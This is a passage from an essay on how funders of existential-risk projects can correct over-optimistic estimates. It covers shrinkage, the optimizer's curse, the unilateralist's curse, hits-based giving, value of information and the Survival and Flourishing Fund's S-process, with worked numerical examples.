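Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued for correcting such estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as a gift's expected value. Some of them had concluded that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones, because saving humanity is worth so much that any chance of success would be enough.

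Karnofsky compared such estimates to restaurant reviews. Most people would prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate corrected for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

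This is an example of shrinkage, and the correction is larger for beers with fewer reviews. A project has no count of reviews, so the evaluator uses the likely size of the error instead. The evaluator also needs a prior, which describes how good the project would probably be, judging only from similar projects. If the prior and the errors both follow normal distributions, then

weight on the estimate = spread² / (spread² + error²)

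adjusted estimate = prior mean + weight × (estimate − prior mean)

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the true values of similar projects, and "error" is the standard deviation of the mistakes in the estimate.

Projects can differ in value by factors of ten or more, so it is better to apply the formula to powers of ten. Suppose similar projects centre on 1 unit of benefit per dollar with a spread of 0.5, which means that about two thirds of them fall between 0.3 and 3 units. The evaluator's estimate for a new project is 100 units, or 10², with an error of 1. The weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the adjusted estimate is 10 to the power of 0.2 × 2, or about 2.5. The answer depends heavily on the error:

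| Error (powers of ten) | Weight on the estimate | An estimate of 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 84 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.3 |

Karnofsky objected to evaluators who cut a suspicious estimate by a round figure. In this example, a tenfold cut would be right if the error were 0.5, far too small if it were 1, and much too large if it were 0.1. He recommended looking for several independent lines of analysis. Four independent estimates of 100, each with an error of 1, would have a combined error of 0.5 and justify an answer of 10, but four estimates from experts who share a source would justify a lower answer.

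Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. With an error of 1, an estimate of 0.01 would rise to 0.4. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need this kind of adjustment and said he would raise a below-average figure. He added that Karnofsky's argument was an objection to calculating expected value from unadjusted figures, not to maximising expected value.

The adjusted figures above are medians. For an error of 1, the mean is about 4.3, because the remaining uncertainty is still lopsided. Shrinkage greatly reduces the gap between the median and the mean. For example, the laboratory scheme's three inputs have a combined error of about 0.75 powers of ten, and its unadjusted cost per basis point was $20 million on the median and $4.5 million on the mean. If similar projects typically cost $200 million per basis point, with a spread of 0.5 powers of ten,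 shrinkage raises the scheme's estimated cost to about $99 million on the median and $62 million on the mean. The unadjusted mean was so favourable because the simulation treated the evaluator's ignorance as a real chance of enormous benefits.

### Where the prior comes from

Karnofsky doubted that anyone could properly justify a prior for a charity. An evaluator could compare a charity that treats intestinal worms with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and Karnofsky had figures for none of these groups. Even BeerAdvocate, which has an average score to work from, had to choose how many imaginary reviews to add. Karnofsky believed that the site once used a higher number and that lowering it changed the rankings dramatically.

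Companies that run many experiments can estimate a prior from data. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for Meta, which uses randomised trials to decide what to launch. The method sets the prior from data and shrinks each result by an amount that depends on the experiment. In simulations and in tests at Meta, it reduced bias more than existing methods did. But in an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warned that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when analysts look only at selected winners.

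No funder has measured how much existential risk its past grants removed, so an evaluator has no comparable data. A funder may have a file of old estimates, but these vary more than the projects themselves because they include errors. If the errors are independent of the true values, the evaluator can subtract them:

true spread² = spread of the estimates² − error²

Suppose the old estimates have a spread of 1.1 powers of ten and an error of 1 power of ten. The true spread is then √(1.21 − 1), which is about 0.46, and a new estimate of 100 with the same error falls to 2.2. If the error were 0.9, the true spread would be 0.63 and the new estimate would fall to 4.6. This correction does not help if the old estimates were all too high, because the centre of the prior is then too high as well.

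The spread can also affect where an evaluator places the centre of the distribution. David Barry, a reader of the GiveWell post, considered a treatment that was thought to save a life for $100 and to be among the best 5 per cent. A typical charity would save a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of comparable charities differed tenfold in cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they differed 10,000-fold.

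The tail of the prior, which describes how common extraordinary projects are, can matter even more. Suppose 19 out of 20 projects come from the ordinary group that centres on 1, and one in 20 from an exceptional group that centres on 100 with the same spread. An estimate of 100 with an error of 1 then implies a 21 per cent chance that the project is exceptional, and the mean of the adjusted estimate rises from 4.3 to about 39. Two evaluators who agree about the project and about 95 per cent of its competitors can therefore differ ninefold about its value because they disagree about rare cases that neither has observed.

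Ord and Karnofsky disagreed about the tail of the prior for extreme claims. Karnofsky considered Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless given $10. He used a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assumed that a claim of size X has an equally large error. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and only 0.01 for a claim of 100, so bigger claims deserve less attention. Ord replied that neither a normal nor a lognormal prior suits such cases. If Ord is right, the formula does not justify ignoring a small chance of preventing extinction, but it still shows that a rough estimate of that chance needs a large correction.

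Karnofsky's own solution was to rely openly on intuition, which he thought drew on more information than he could put into a formula. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him, saw the formula mainly as a way to show that taking estimates literally is misleading. Another commenter objected that projects may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. This is a serious problem for existential risk, where nobody has a feel for the difference between 0.1 and 10 basis points. An evaluator can instead try two or three priors, including one with a heavy tail, and tell the funder which ones would support the grant.

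### The optimizer's curse

Funders usually compare many projects and support the ones that look best. This makes overestimates more likely, even if the evaluator has no bias towards any project. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose ten projects are equally good, and an evaluator estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same standard deviation. The estimates differ only because of these errors, so the project with the highest estimate is probably the one with the largest upward error. The table shows how far the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average.

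| Number of equally good projects | Average overestimate of the best-looking one (standard deviations of the error) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | About 2 |

The first four figures come from Smith and Winkler, and the last comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If the standard deviation of the error is one power of ten, 1.54 standard deviations is a factor of about 35.

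Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the projects being equally good. The project with the highest estimate is estimated at least as highly as the truly best project, but its true value is no higher. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it by at least as much as they overestimate the truly best project. If the errors are unbiased, the overestimate for the truly best project averages zero, so the overestimate for the project with the highest estimate must average zero or more.

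Real differences between projects reduce the overestimate more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. They simulated three options whose true values were one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, and reported an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation, although the decision maker would still choose the best option 73 per cent of the time. With gaps twice as large, the overestimate is still 0.21.

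The curse is weaker when all the projects share the same errors. If an evaluator uses the same baseline risk for ten pandemic projects and it is too high, all ten look better than they are, but the error doesn't help one project beat another. It still matters when the funder compares the winner with the bar for funding or with a project on nuclear war.

If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the curse without any further deduction for the number of projects. Suppose the ten projects have true values with a spread of 0.5 powers of ten, and the estimates have an error of 1 power of ten. Averaging in powers of ten, the best-looking project will appear about 50 times as good as a typical one, but its true value will be about 2.2 times a typical one's, which is also what the formula gives.

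Shrinkage can also change which project ranks first. Suppose one project has an estimate of 100 with an error of 1, and another has an estimate of 20 with an error of 0.3. Their adjusted estimates are 2.5 and about 9, so the second should rank higher. If all the errors are the same size and the projects share a prior, the order stays the same. In that case, a funder who has decided to support exactly one project does not need the correction, but a funder who wants to know whether the top project is worth its cost does. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar distinction for randomised experiments between identifying the best treatment and estimating how good it is, and the best correction depends on the goal.

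Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such a correction are supposed to come from, and offers a method that needs no prior. The evaluator sets the lowest acceptable value and asks how wrong each estimate could be before the project fell below it:

robustness = (estimate − lowest acceptable value) / error

If the funder will accept 5 units of benefit per dollar, the rough estimate of 100 can be too high by 1.3 times its error and still meet that threshold. The better-supported estimate of 20 can be too high by 2 times its error, so the second project is safer. If the funder requires 15 units, the first is safer (0.8 against 0.4). This check is useful when people can't agree on a prior, but the evaluator still has to know the size of the errors, and the method doesn't estimate how good the chosen project is.

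The optimizer's curse also affects evaluators who avoid numbers. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares feelings about several charities is also choosing the best of several uncertain judgements. An evaluator who heard about 30 projects in conversation and wrote up the most exciting one should correct for having chosen it from 30, even if they wrote down only one estimate.

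### The record of comparable projects

Taking the outside view means judging a project by how comparable projects turned out. A project's organisers know its details well but are often too optimistic, as GiveWell found with its grantees' timelines.

Suppose the organisers of the laboratory scheme promise an 80 per cent chance of success, a cost of $2 million and five years of benefit before new technology makes the course obsolete. The evaluator finds 20 earlier schemes that trained staff in dangerous workplaces. Nine of them succeeded, they typically cost 40 per cent more than planned, and they typically started a year late. These invented figures would change the benefit per dollar by a factor of

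(0.45 / 0.80) × (1 / 1.4) × (4 / 5) = 0.32

The scheme would be worth about a third of what the organisers claimed. An evaluator whose prior is based on the actual results of similar projects should not also make this deduction, because those results already include the failures, delays and overruns.

Comparable projects are harder to find for a new kind of project. An inflatable shelter against mirror bacteria could be compared with bunkers, cleanrooms, medical devices or new companies, and these may have very different success rates. A narrow class resembles the project more closely but has few members. If one of three similar shelters had worked, a 95 per cent interval for the success rate would run from about 1 to 91 per cent. The success rate of 200 new companies could be estimated much more precisely, but it would be less relevant to shelters.

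BeerAdvocate's formula can combine the success rate of the broad class with the record of the three real shelters. If 40 per cent of projects in the broad class succeed, the evaluator can count this as ten imaginary projects, four of them successful. If one of the three shelters succeeded, the estimate is 5/13, or 38 per cent, and if all three did, it is 7/13, or 54 per cent. The choice of ten is again a judgement, so it makes sense to try other numbers.

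An evaluator can also use a different reference class for each claim. Medical devices may be a good guide to whether the shelter passes its safety tests, and new companies to whether its makers stay in business. The evaluator can use the outside view to correct these early steps of the estimate, but has to rely on expert judgement for the last step, because no reference class shows how often a surviving group rebuilds civilisation.

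### When any one funder can go ahead

Some projects could raise existential risk, not just waste money. For example, a team might propose to publish a method for making a virus more transmissible so that others can develop defences. If several funders could each pay for the work, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic one.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this leads to too many harmful projects, even when everyone involved wants to do good. If each of N actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project good, then

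probability that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the probability that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but one was enough, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

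A majority vote largely solves the problem when the errors are independent. A veto stops a larger number of harmful projects, but also many good ones. The table assumes that each of the five actors also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good project harmful.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 41% | Over 99.9% |
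| At least three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Under the veto, one mistaken pessimist can stop a good project. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem, in reverse, as one mistaken optimist starting a harmful project. The vote works because the actors judge separately. If all five relied on the same report, they would all be wrong whenever it was wrong, and the probability of going ahead with a harmful project would be 10 per cent under every rule.

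Funders can get part of this benefit without a vote. Before paying for a project that could do harm, a funder can ask who else has considered it and why any of them refused. Four refusals on safety grounds are strong evidence of danger if the funders reached them separately, but a refusal for lack of money is not evidence of danger. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious actors should be when they cannot consult one another. In their example, the true value of a project and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1.

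If the danger is that people will learn about a method, describing it to ten other funders to get their opinions may do the damage. A poll of people able to carry out a project may also be biased towards going ahead, because those who thought it harmful may have stopped developing that ability. A funder could therefore include people who have left the field or always refused to enter it.

There is also a historical objection, that unilateral acts have usually helped. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought this would do more harm than good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this argument and quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that their principle might not have improved history. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier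 societies may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the curse pushed them in a useful direction. The objection is a good reason not to require agreement for every unusual idea. It is less persuasive for work on dangerous pathogens, where one mistake could do more harm than many successes do good.

### Hits-based giving

All these corrections favour projects with good evidence. In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky set out a different approach, hits-based giving, in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He was willing to support work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. A year later, he told an audience that ten big bets could produce a very good return overall even if nine failed miserably (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

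Karnofsky's main examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the contraceptive pill. Neither had strong evidence in advance that it would succeed. He argued that good evidence usually takes sustained, well-funded work to produce, so a funder who demands it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. He also wanted few people to make each decision, because a compromise between many people is likely to be reasonable but unlikely to be extraordinary.

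This is a good argument against refusing every project that lacks strong evidence, but shrinkage does not require refusing them all. Under the earlier prior, a speculative project with an estimate of 10,000 and an error of 1 has an adjusted estimate of 6.3. A thoroughly studied project with an estimate of 5 and an error of 0.1 has an adjusted estimate of 4.7. The speculative project still ranks higher, but by much less than it did before adjustment.

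A funder who accepts that many grants will fail is still subject to the optimizer's curse. Coefficient Giving's updated essay *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally good: one that would certainly prevent 500 deaths, and one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. That holds only if the 10 per cent is correct. If the funder picked the second grant because it looked best among many rough guesses, the true chance might be 2 per cent. The grant would then prevent 100 deaths on average, a fifth as many as the safe grant. Coefficient Giving says it suspects its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that this can be a practical reason to choose lower-risk grants.

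Hits-based giving is a reason to change the prior. If one project in 20 belongs to an exceptional group, an evaluator should shrink high estimates much less than if all projects are ordinary. Careful investigation also becomes more useful. In the earlier example, an estimate of 100 with an error of 1 implied a 21 per cent chance that the project was exceptional. If further work halved the error and the estimate stayed at 100, that chance would rise to 74 per cent.

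The evidence for such a heavy tail is mostly a list of successes. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failed projects behind each success, but said he had chosen his examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. The shortness of that list makes it more plausible that large successes are not extremely rare, but it doesn't establish whether they are one grant in 20 or one in 500. Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to have it done.

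Coefficient Giving now lists its own successes. It began funding David Baker's work on protein design in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also lists disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, most of which did not lead to the funding it sought. These examples are better evidence than historical anecdotes because the funder supported the work itself, but it chose which examples to describe. A full count would need to cover many grants. If one grant in 20 were a hit, a funder that made 20 grants would still have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no hits.

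Even a complete list of past grants would not show how many lowered the chance of extinction, because nobody can observe that. A funder can count visible successes, such as a new law or a working filter, and use them to improve the prior that a project will achieve that kind of intermediate result. The share of projects that are exceptionally good at reducing extinction risk remains a judgement, and an evaluator who relies on it should state the fraction they expect.

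Karnofsky's preference for few decision-makers is safer for some projects than for others. If the worst result of the laboratory scheme is an empty classroom, one well-informed enthusiast can reasonably approve it against the advice of colleagues. But if a project would publish a way to make a virus more transmissible, and any funder can approve it alone, the decision falls to the funder who most overestimates its value. The hits-based approach partly allows for this, since Karnofsky advised considering the worst plausible case and finding out why other funders had said no.

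## Choosing between funding, a pilot, more research and refusal

Once the evaluator has a corrected estimate, they can recommend funding the project, paying for a pilot, doing more research, or refusing. A pilot or further research costs money and takes time, so it makes sense only if the result could change what the funder does.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding:

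value of information = expected value of choosing after the answer − expected value of the best choice now

Suppose a national version of the imagined laboratory training scheme costs $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of working. If it works, it is worth $40 million to the funder, which is what a funder willing to pay $100 million per basis point of existential risk would pay for a reduction of 0.4 basis points. Funding it now has an expected value of 0.2 × $40 million − $10 million = −$2 million, so a funder who cannot learn more should refuse. The scheme is worth funding only if its chance of working is above 25 per cent (10/40).

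If a funder could find out for certain whether the scheme would work, it would fund the scheme one time in five and gain $30 million each time. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, and no research can be worth more.

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a pilot succeeds in 80 per cent of cases where the full scheme would work and in 20 per cent of cases where it would not. The chance of a successful pilot is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and half of these successes come from schemes that would work. Funding after a success is worth 0.5 × 40 − 10 = $10 million, so the pilot is worth 0.32 × 10 = $3.2 million. By the same calculation, an expert's opinion is worth $0.4 million if the expert approves of 60 per cent of schemes that would work and 40 per cent of those that would not.

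| Source of information | Chance of a favourable answer | Chance the scheme works after one | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 20% | 100% | $6 million |
| Pilot | 32% | 50% | $3.2 million |
| One interview | 44% | 27% | $0.4 million |

The interview is worth much less than the pilot, but $400,000 is still far more than an hour of an expert's time costs.

A second expert who judges independently and is equally accurate raises the total value of the interviews to $0.88 million. The funder then pays only if both experts approve, which leaves a 36 per cent chance that the scheme works. If the second expert instead repeats the first one's answer nine times in ten and judges independently the rest of the time, the two interviews are worth $0.448 million, so the second adds only $48,000 instead of $480,000. A second expert who always repeats the first adds nothing.

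Whether to interview anyone before a pilot depends on what the pilot costs. If it costs $1 million, it is worth running whatever the expert thinks, and the funder would make the same decision from its result either way, so the interview is worth nothing. If the pilot costs $2 million, the funder should run it only after a favourable interview. That plan is worth $1.36 million, compared with $1.2 million for going straight to the pilot.

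Pilots are most useful when the funder is close to undecided. In this example, the pilot can change the decision only if the scheme's chance of working before the pilot is between about 8 and 57 per cent. Below that range, the funder should refuse even if the pilot succeeds, and above it, the funder should pay even if the pilot fails. Delay can also make the pilot worthless, as it would here if a ministry bought new equipment before the pilot ended and left the scheme worth only $20 million.

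### Finding the question most worth answering

An evaluator usually has time to investigate only one or two of the uncertainties in a proposal. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the most informative ones in *Conditional Trees*. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person gave a probability, then named events that would change it greatly and were at least 10 per cent likely. Events later on a branch of the tree had to be at least 10 per cent likely if an earlier event happened.

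The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to have a clear outcome. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several specified things, such as preventing at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

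A question's score depends on how far the answer is expected to move a forecaster's belief. An event that would be very alarming scores poorly if it almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues express the result as a percentage of the most that any question could reveal. The training scheme can illustrate the idea, using squared changes in belief to keep the arithmetic short:

share of maximum = expected squared change in belief / (0.2 × 0.8)

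| Event | Its chance | Chance the scheme works if it happens | If it does not | Share of maximum | Value to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inquiry finds that such training would have prevented a fatal leak | 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 3% | $0.26 million |
| A similar scheme abroad reports far fewer errors | 40% | 35% | 10% | 9% | $1.6 million |
| Another safety officer endorses the scheme | 50% | 24% | 16% | 1% | Nothing |

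The last column shows why a funder should not rely on the score alone. The endorsement would change the evaluator's belief, but 24 and 16 per cent are both below the 25 per cent needed for funding.

The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, scored only 6.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best platform question.

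The ninefold result depends on eight people who made difficult forecasts very quickly. The interviews also had an advantage, because the platforms weren't trying to find questions that would change anyone's mind about extinction. And the scores measure how much people expected to change their minds, which the biosecurity surveys suggest may differ from how much they actually change them.

People also disagreed about which questions mattered. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical of AI risk, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, who were very concerned about AI risk, also valued questions about whether researchers had made advanced AI safe. An evaluator should therefore calculate a question's value from the funder's own beliefs.

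The full method takes too much work for most grants, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. When an expert names something that would halve or double their estimate, the evaluator can ask how likely it is and what the expert's estimate would be if it happened and if it didn't. Those three numbers are enough to rank the questions.

### Paying in stages

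A funder can make later payments depend on milestones. A milestone is useful if a good project is much more likely to reach it than a bad one, so the evaluator should estimate both probabilities before choosing it.

| Milestone for the training scheme | Chance if the scheme would work | Chance if it would not | Chance it works after reaching the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a director by June | 90% | 85% | 21% |
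| One laboratory has no infections for a year | 82% | 67% | 23% |
| Dangerous errors in observed drills fall by a third | 70% | 20% | 47% |

Only the drill results could justify funding the full scheme. Infections are too rare for a year's record to show whether training works, even though that record looks more relevant. A laboratory that has logged four infections in ten years averages 0.4 a year, so it has a 67 per cent chance (e⁻⁰·⁴) of a year without infections even if training has no effect. If training halved the rate, the chance would be 82 per cent.

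The funder should write the stopping condition before the first payment, because someone who has worked with a likeable team for a year can find encouragement in almost any result. The condition could be "We will stop if errors in the drills have not fallen by a third after 12 months." It also helps to name someone outside the project to judge whether the condition has been met.

A strict condition will stop some good projects, in this case 30 per cent of them. If the funder accepted a fall of a quarter instead, 85 per cent of good projects and 45 per cent of bad ones would pass. The value of the pilot would drop from $2.6 million to $1.5 million, because the extra bad projects would cost more than the extra good ones would gain.

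For some projects, such as refuges, a pilot cannot test the part that matters. Suppose the evaluator gives a refuge a 50 per cent chance of working as a building and, if it does, a 2 per cent chance of being decisive in a catastrophe. The overall chance is 1 per cent, and a completely successful trial of the building would raise it to 2 per cent. If the funder needs at least 5 per cent, the trial is a waste of money. Before paying for any pilot, an evaluator can ask whether the funder would back the project if the pilot went as well as possible.

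The same trial could be valuable to a funder who needs only 0.8 per cent. That funder would otherwise build the refuge, so a failed trial would save them the whole cost of an unusable building.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, pays some of its money early. Its Speculation Grants usually reach an organisation within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. SFF deducts the early payment from any larger amount recommended in the full round, but the organisation keeps the whole payment if the recommendation is smaller. ALLFED, the resilient-foods organisation, had $40,000 from a Speculation Grant in 2025 when it was recommended for $30,000 in the full round.

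These grants are meant to get money out faster, so they are not pilots. The fund's operator explained this purpose in a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a critical post by one of the fund's evaluators. The fund also offers matching pledges, which it pays only if other donors contribute. These made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended in 2025. A matching pledge tests whether other donors like a project, but their support is weak evidence that the project works, especially if they have all read the same recommendation.

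### How funders combine evaluators' judgements

Suppose a funder has $400,000 and two evaluators, A and B. Each evaluator has rated how much good the first, second and third $100,000 would do for each of three projects.

| Project | A's ratings | B's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Training scheme | 6, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 2 |
| Shelter | 9, 5, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Food research | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 1 |

The funder could make one grantmaker, A or B, solely responsible for the decision. A would split the money equally between the shelter and the training scheme, and B would split it between the training scheme and food research. A single grantmaker can act quickly, learn from earlier grants and answer for the results, but nobody corrects that person's blind spots.

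A committee could average the ratings instead. The training scheme would get $200,000, and the shelter and food research would get $100,000 each. Averaging limits the damage one person's mistake can do. But the shelter's first $100,000 has an average rating of 4.5 because one evaluator thinks it the best project and the other thinks it useless, and a committee that sees only averages may never discuss why they disagree.

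The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, keeps such disagreements visible. Its 2026 main round works roughly as follows:

1. Organisations apply. An application needs a Speculation Grant to be guaranteed consideration, though an evaluator can occasionally add one without it. Over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant.
2. The fund and Tallinn choose the evaluators, whom they call recommenders. Six cover the main track, and three each cover special tracks on freedom and fairness.
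3. The recommenders skim all the applications, of which there were about 200 in 2026, and form opinions on at least 50. For each of these, they draw a curve that shows how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding.
4. They discuss their differences and revise their curves.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves to show how much he wants to rely on each recommender.
6. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to spend the money. At each turn, the recommender's money goes where they think it would do most good, given what the project has already received.
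7. Tallinn makes the final decision.

In the small example, suppose the funder trusts A and B equally and A goes first. A gives $100,000 to the shelter (9), and B gives $100,000 to the training scheme (8). A then gives a second $100,000 to the shelter (5) rather than to the training scheme (4). B then gives $100,000 to food research (6) rather than to more training (5). The shelter ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each.

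This result favours the project with one enthusiastic supporter over the one that both evaluators like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this preference as deliberate, and it suits a funder who practises hits-based giving. In 2025, the fund partly offset the preference with a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's curves and accounted for $3.6 million of the recommendations.

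The process works less well if somebody misreports their ratings. Suppose B claims that the first $100,000 for training is worth only 5. B's first turn then goes to food research, A pays for the first part of the training scheme, and B adds the second. By understating one rating, B has moved $100,000 from the shelter to training. The fund relies partly on social pressure to prevent this. The blogger thezvi writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants coordinate to avoid gaming the system and shut out people who try.

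Evaluators can recommend very different amounts for the same project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that recommenders on the freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while those on the main track recommended $46,000 and those on the fairness track recommended nothing. A low figure does not always mean a low opinion, since a recommender may leave a good project for someone else to fund. The freedom track also accounted for $14 million of Tallinn's funding, far more than the fund's advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million.

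The recommenders draw curves instead of setting fixed grant sizes, so other donors can reuse their work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the grants that the same curves would produce with more money. The biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the next $5 million, but only $950,000 of the next $15 million.

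Curves are hard to draw well. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the fund's recommenders, reports that a smart, experienced colleague at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, then changed this when challenged. The post also complains of faulty software, a workload far above the promised 30 hours, and a five-month wait for decisions. It still estimates that the fund probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The operator disputed some details and pointed out that the fund had approved over $8 million in Speculation Grants in two months. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticism, but no one has systematically surveyed the evaluators.

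Running such a process is also expensive. Lightspeed Grants, which used it in 2023, paid five evaluators $20,000 each and needed about eight months of staff time, according to a reply in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* A newer platform, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), expects to handle about $20 million in its first round and pays evaluators 2 per cent of what they recommend. This fee rewards evaluators whom funders trust, but it may also encourage them to recommend a grant when they should suggest waiting.

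None of these procedures fully solves the problem of harmful projects. In the example, even if B thinks the shelter is dangerous, B can only refuse to fund it and cannot cancel A's money. The fund lets recommenders publicly disown a grant and marks each objection with an asterisk. In 2025, a recommendation of $667,000 to the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks. As a final safeguard, the funder can read the objections and refuse to pay.

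### When experts disagree about whether a project helps

An evaluator can usually average experts' different estimates of how much a project helps, but averaging is harder to defend when the experts disagree about whether it helps at all.

Suppose a team wants to collect unknown viruses from wild animals so that vaccine developers can prepare for them. Supporters expect this to lead to earlier vaccines, but critics expect that collectors will be infected and that the team will publish a list of viruses that would make good weapons. If the supporters are right, the project lowers existential risk by 2 basis points, and if the critics are right, it raises the risk by 3. One expert thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the supporters are right, which implies an average reduction of 1.25 basis points. Another says 40 per cent, which implies an average increase of 1 basis point. At the midpoint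 of 62.5 per cent, the average is a reduction of 0.125 basis points, so a funder who trusts that figure and has money to spare might go ahead.

Some philosophers and statisticians think an evaluator who uses the midpoint is claiming knowledge nobody has. They would represent the evaluator's belief as the whole range from 40 to 85 per cent, which is called an imprecise probability. Under a common rule called maximality, a funder may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in the range. Funding is better than refusing at 85 per cent but worse at 40, so the rule permits both.

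The main objection is that this doesn't help the funder choose. It can also let a funder miss a guaranteed gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose one project gains 3 units if a theory is true and loses 2 if it is false, while a second loses 2 if the theory is true and gains 3 if it is false. Funding both gains 1 unit either way. But if the funder can say only that the theory's probability is between 20 and 80 per cent, maximality permits refusing each project when it is considered separately. Defenders reply that a sensible funder would consider the two together. That is harder when different grantmakers handle them.

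Robust choice means looking for an option that does tolerably well across the whole range of probabilities. A funder who judges each option by its worst case would refuse the virus project, because funding it could raise the risk by 1 basis point on average. A funder who wants to minimise regret, the gap between the chosen option and the best available one, would accept it, because refusing could forgo a reduction of 1.25 basis points, more than the 1 basis point that funding could add. The worst-case rule lets one pessimistic expert block almost anything, and adding a third option can reverse the regret rule's ranking of the first two. The results of both rules depend on which probabilities the evaluator includes in the range.

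Looking for a better version of the project may help more than choosing a rule. Suppose the team agrees to share its results only with vetted vaccine laboratories. This lowers the benefit to 1 basis point, but also lowers the possible harm to half a basis point. The restricted project then reduces risk by 0.78 basis points on the first expert's view and 0.1 on the second's. It beats refusal across the whole range and is the best of the three options under both the worst-case and regret rules.

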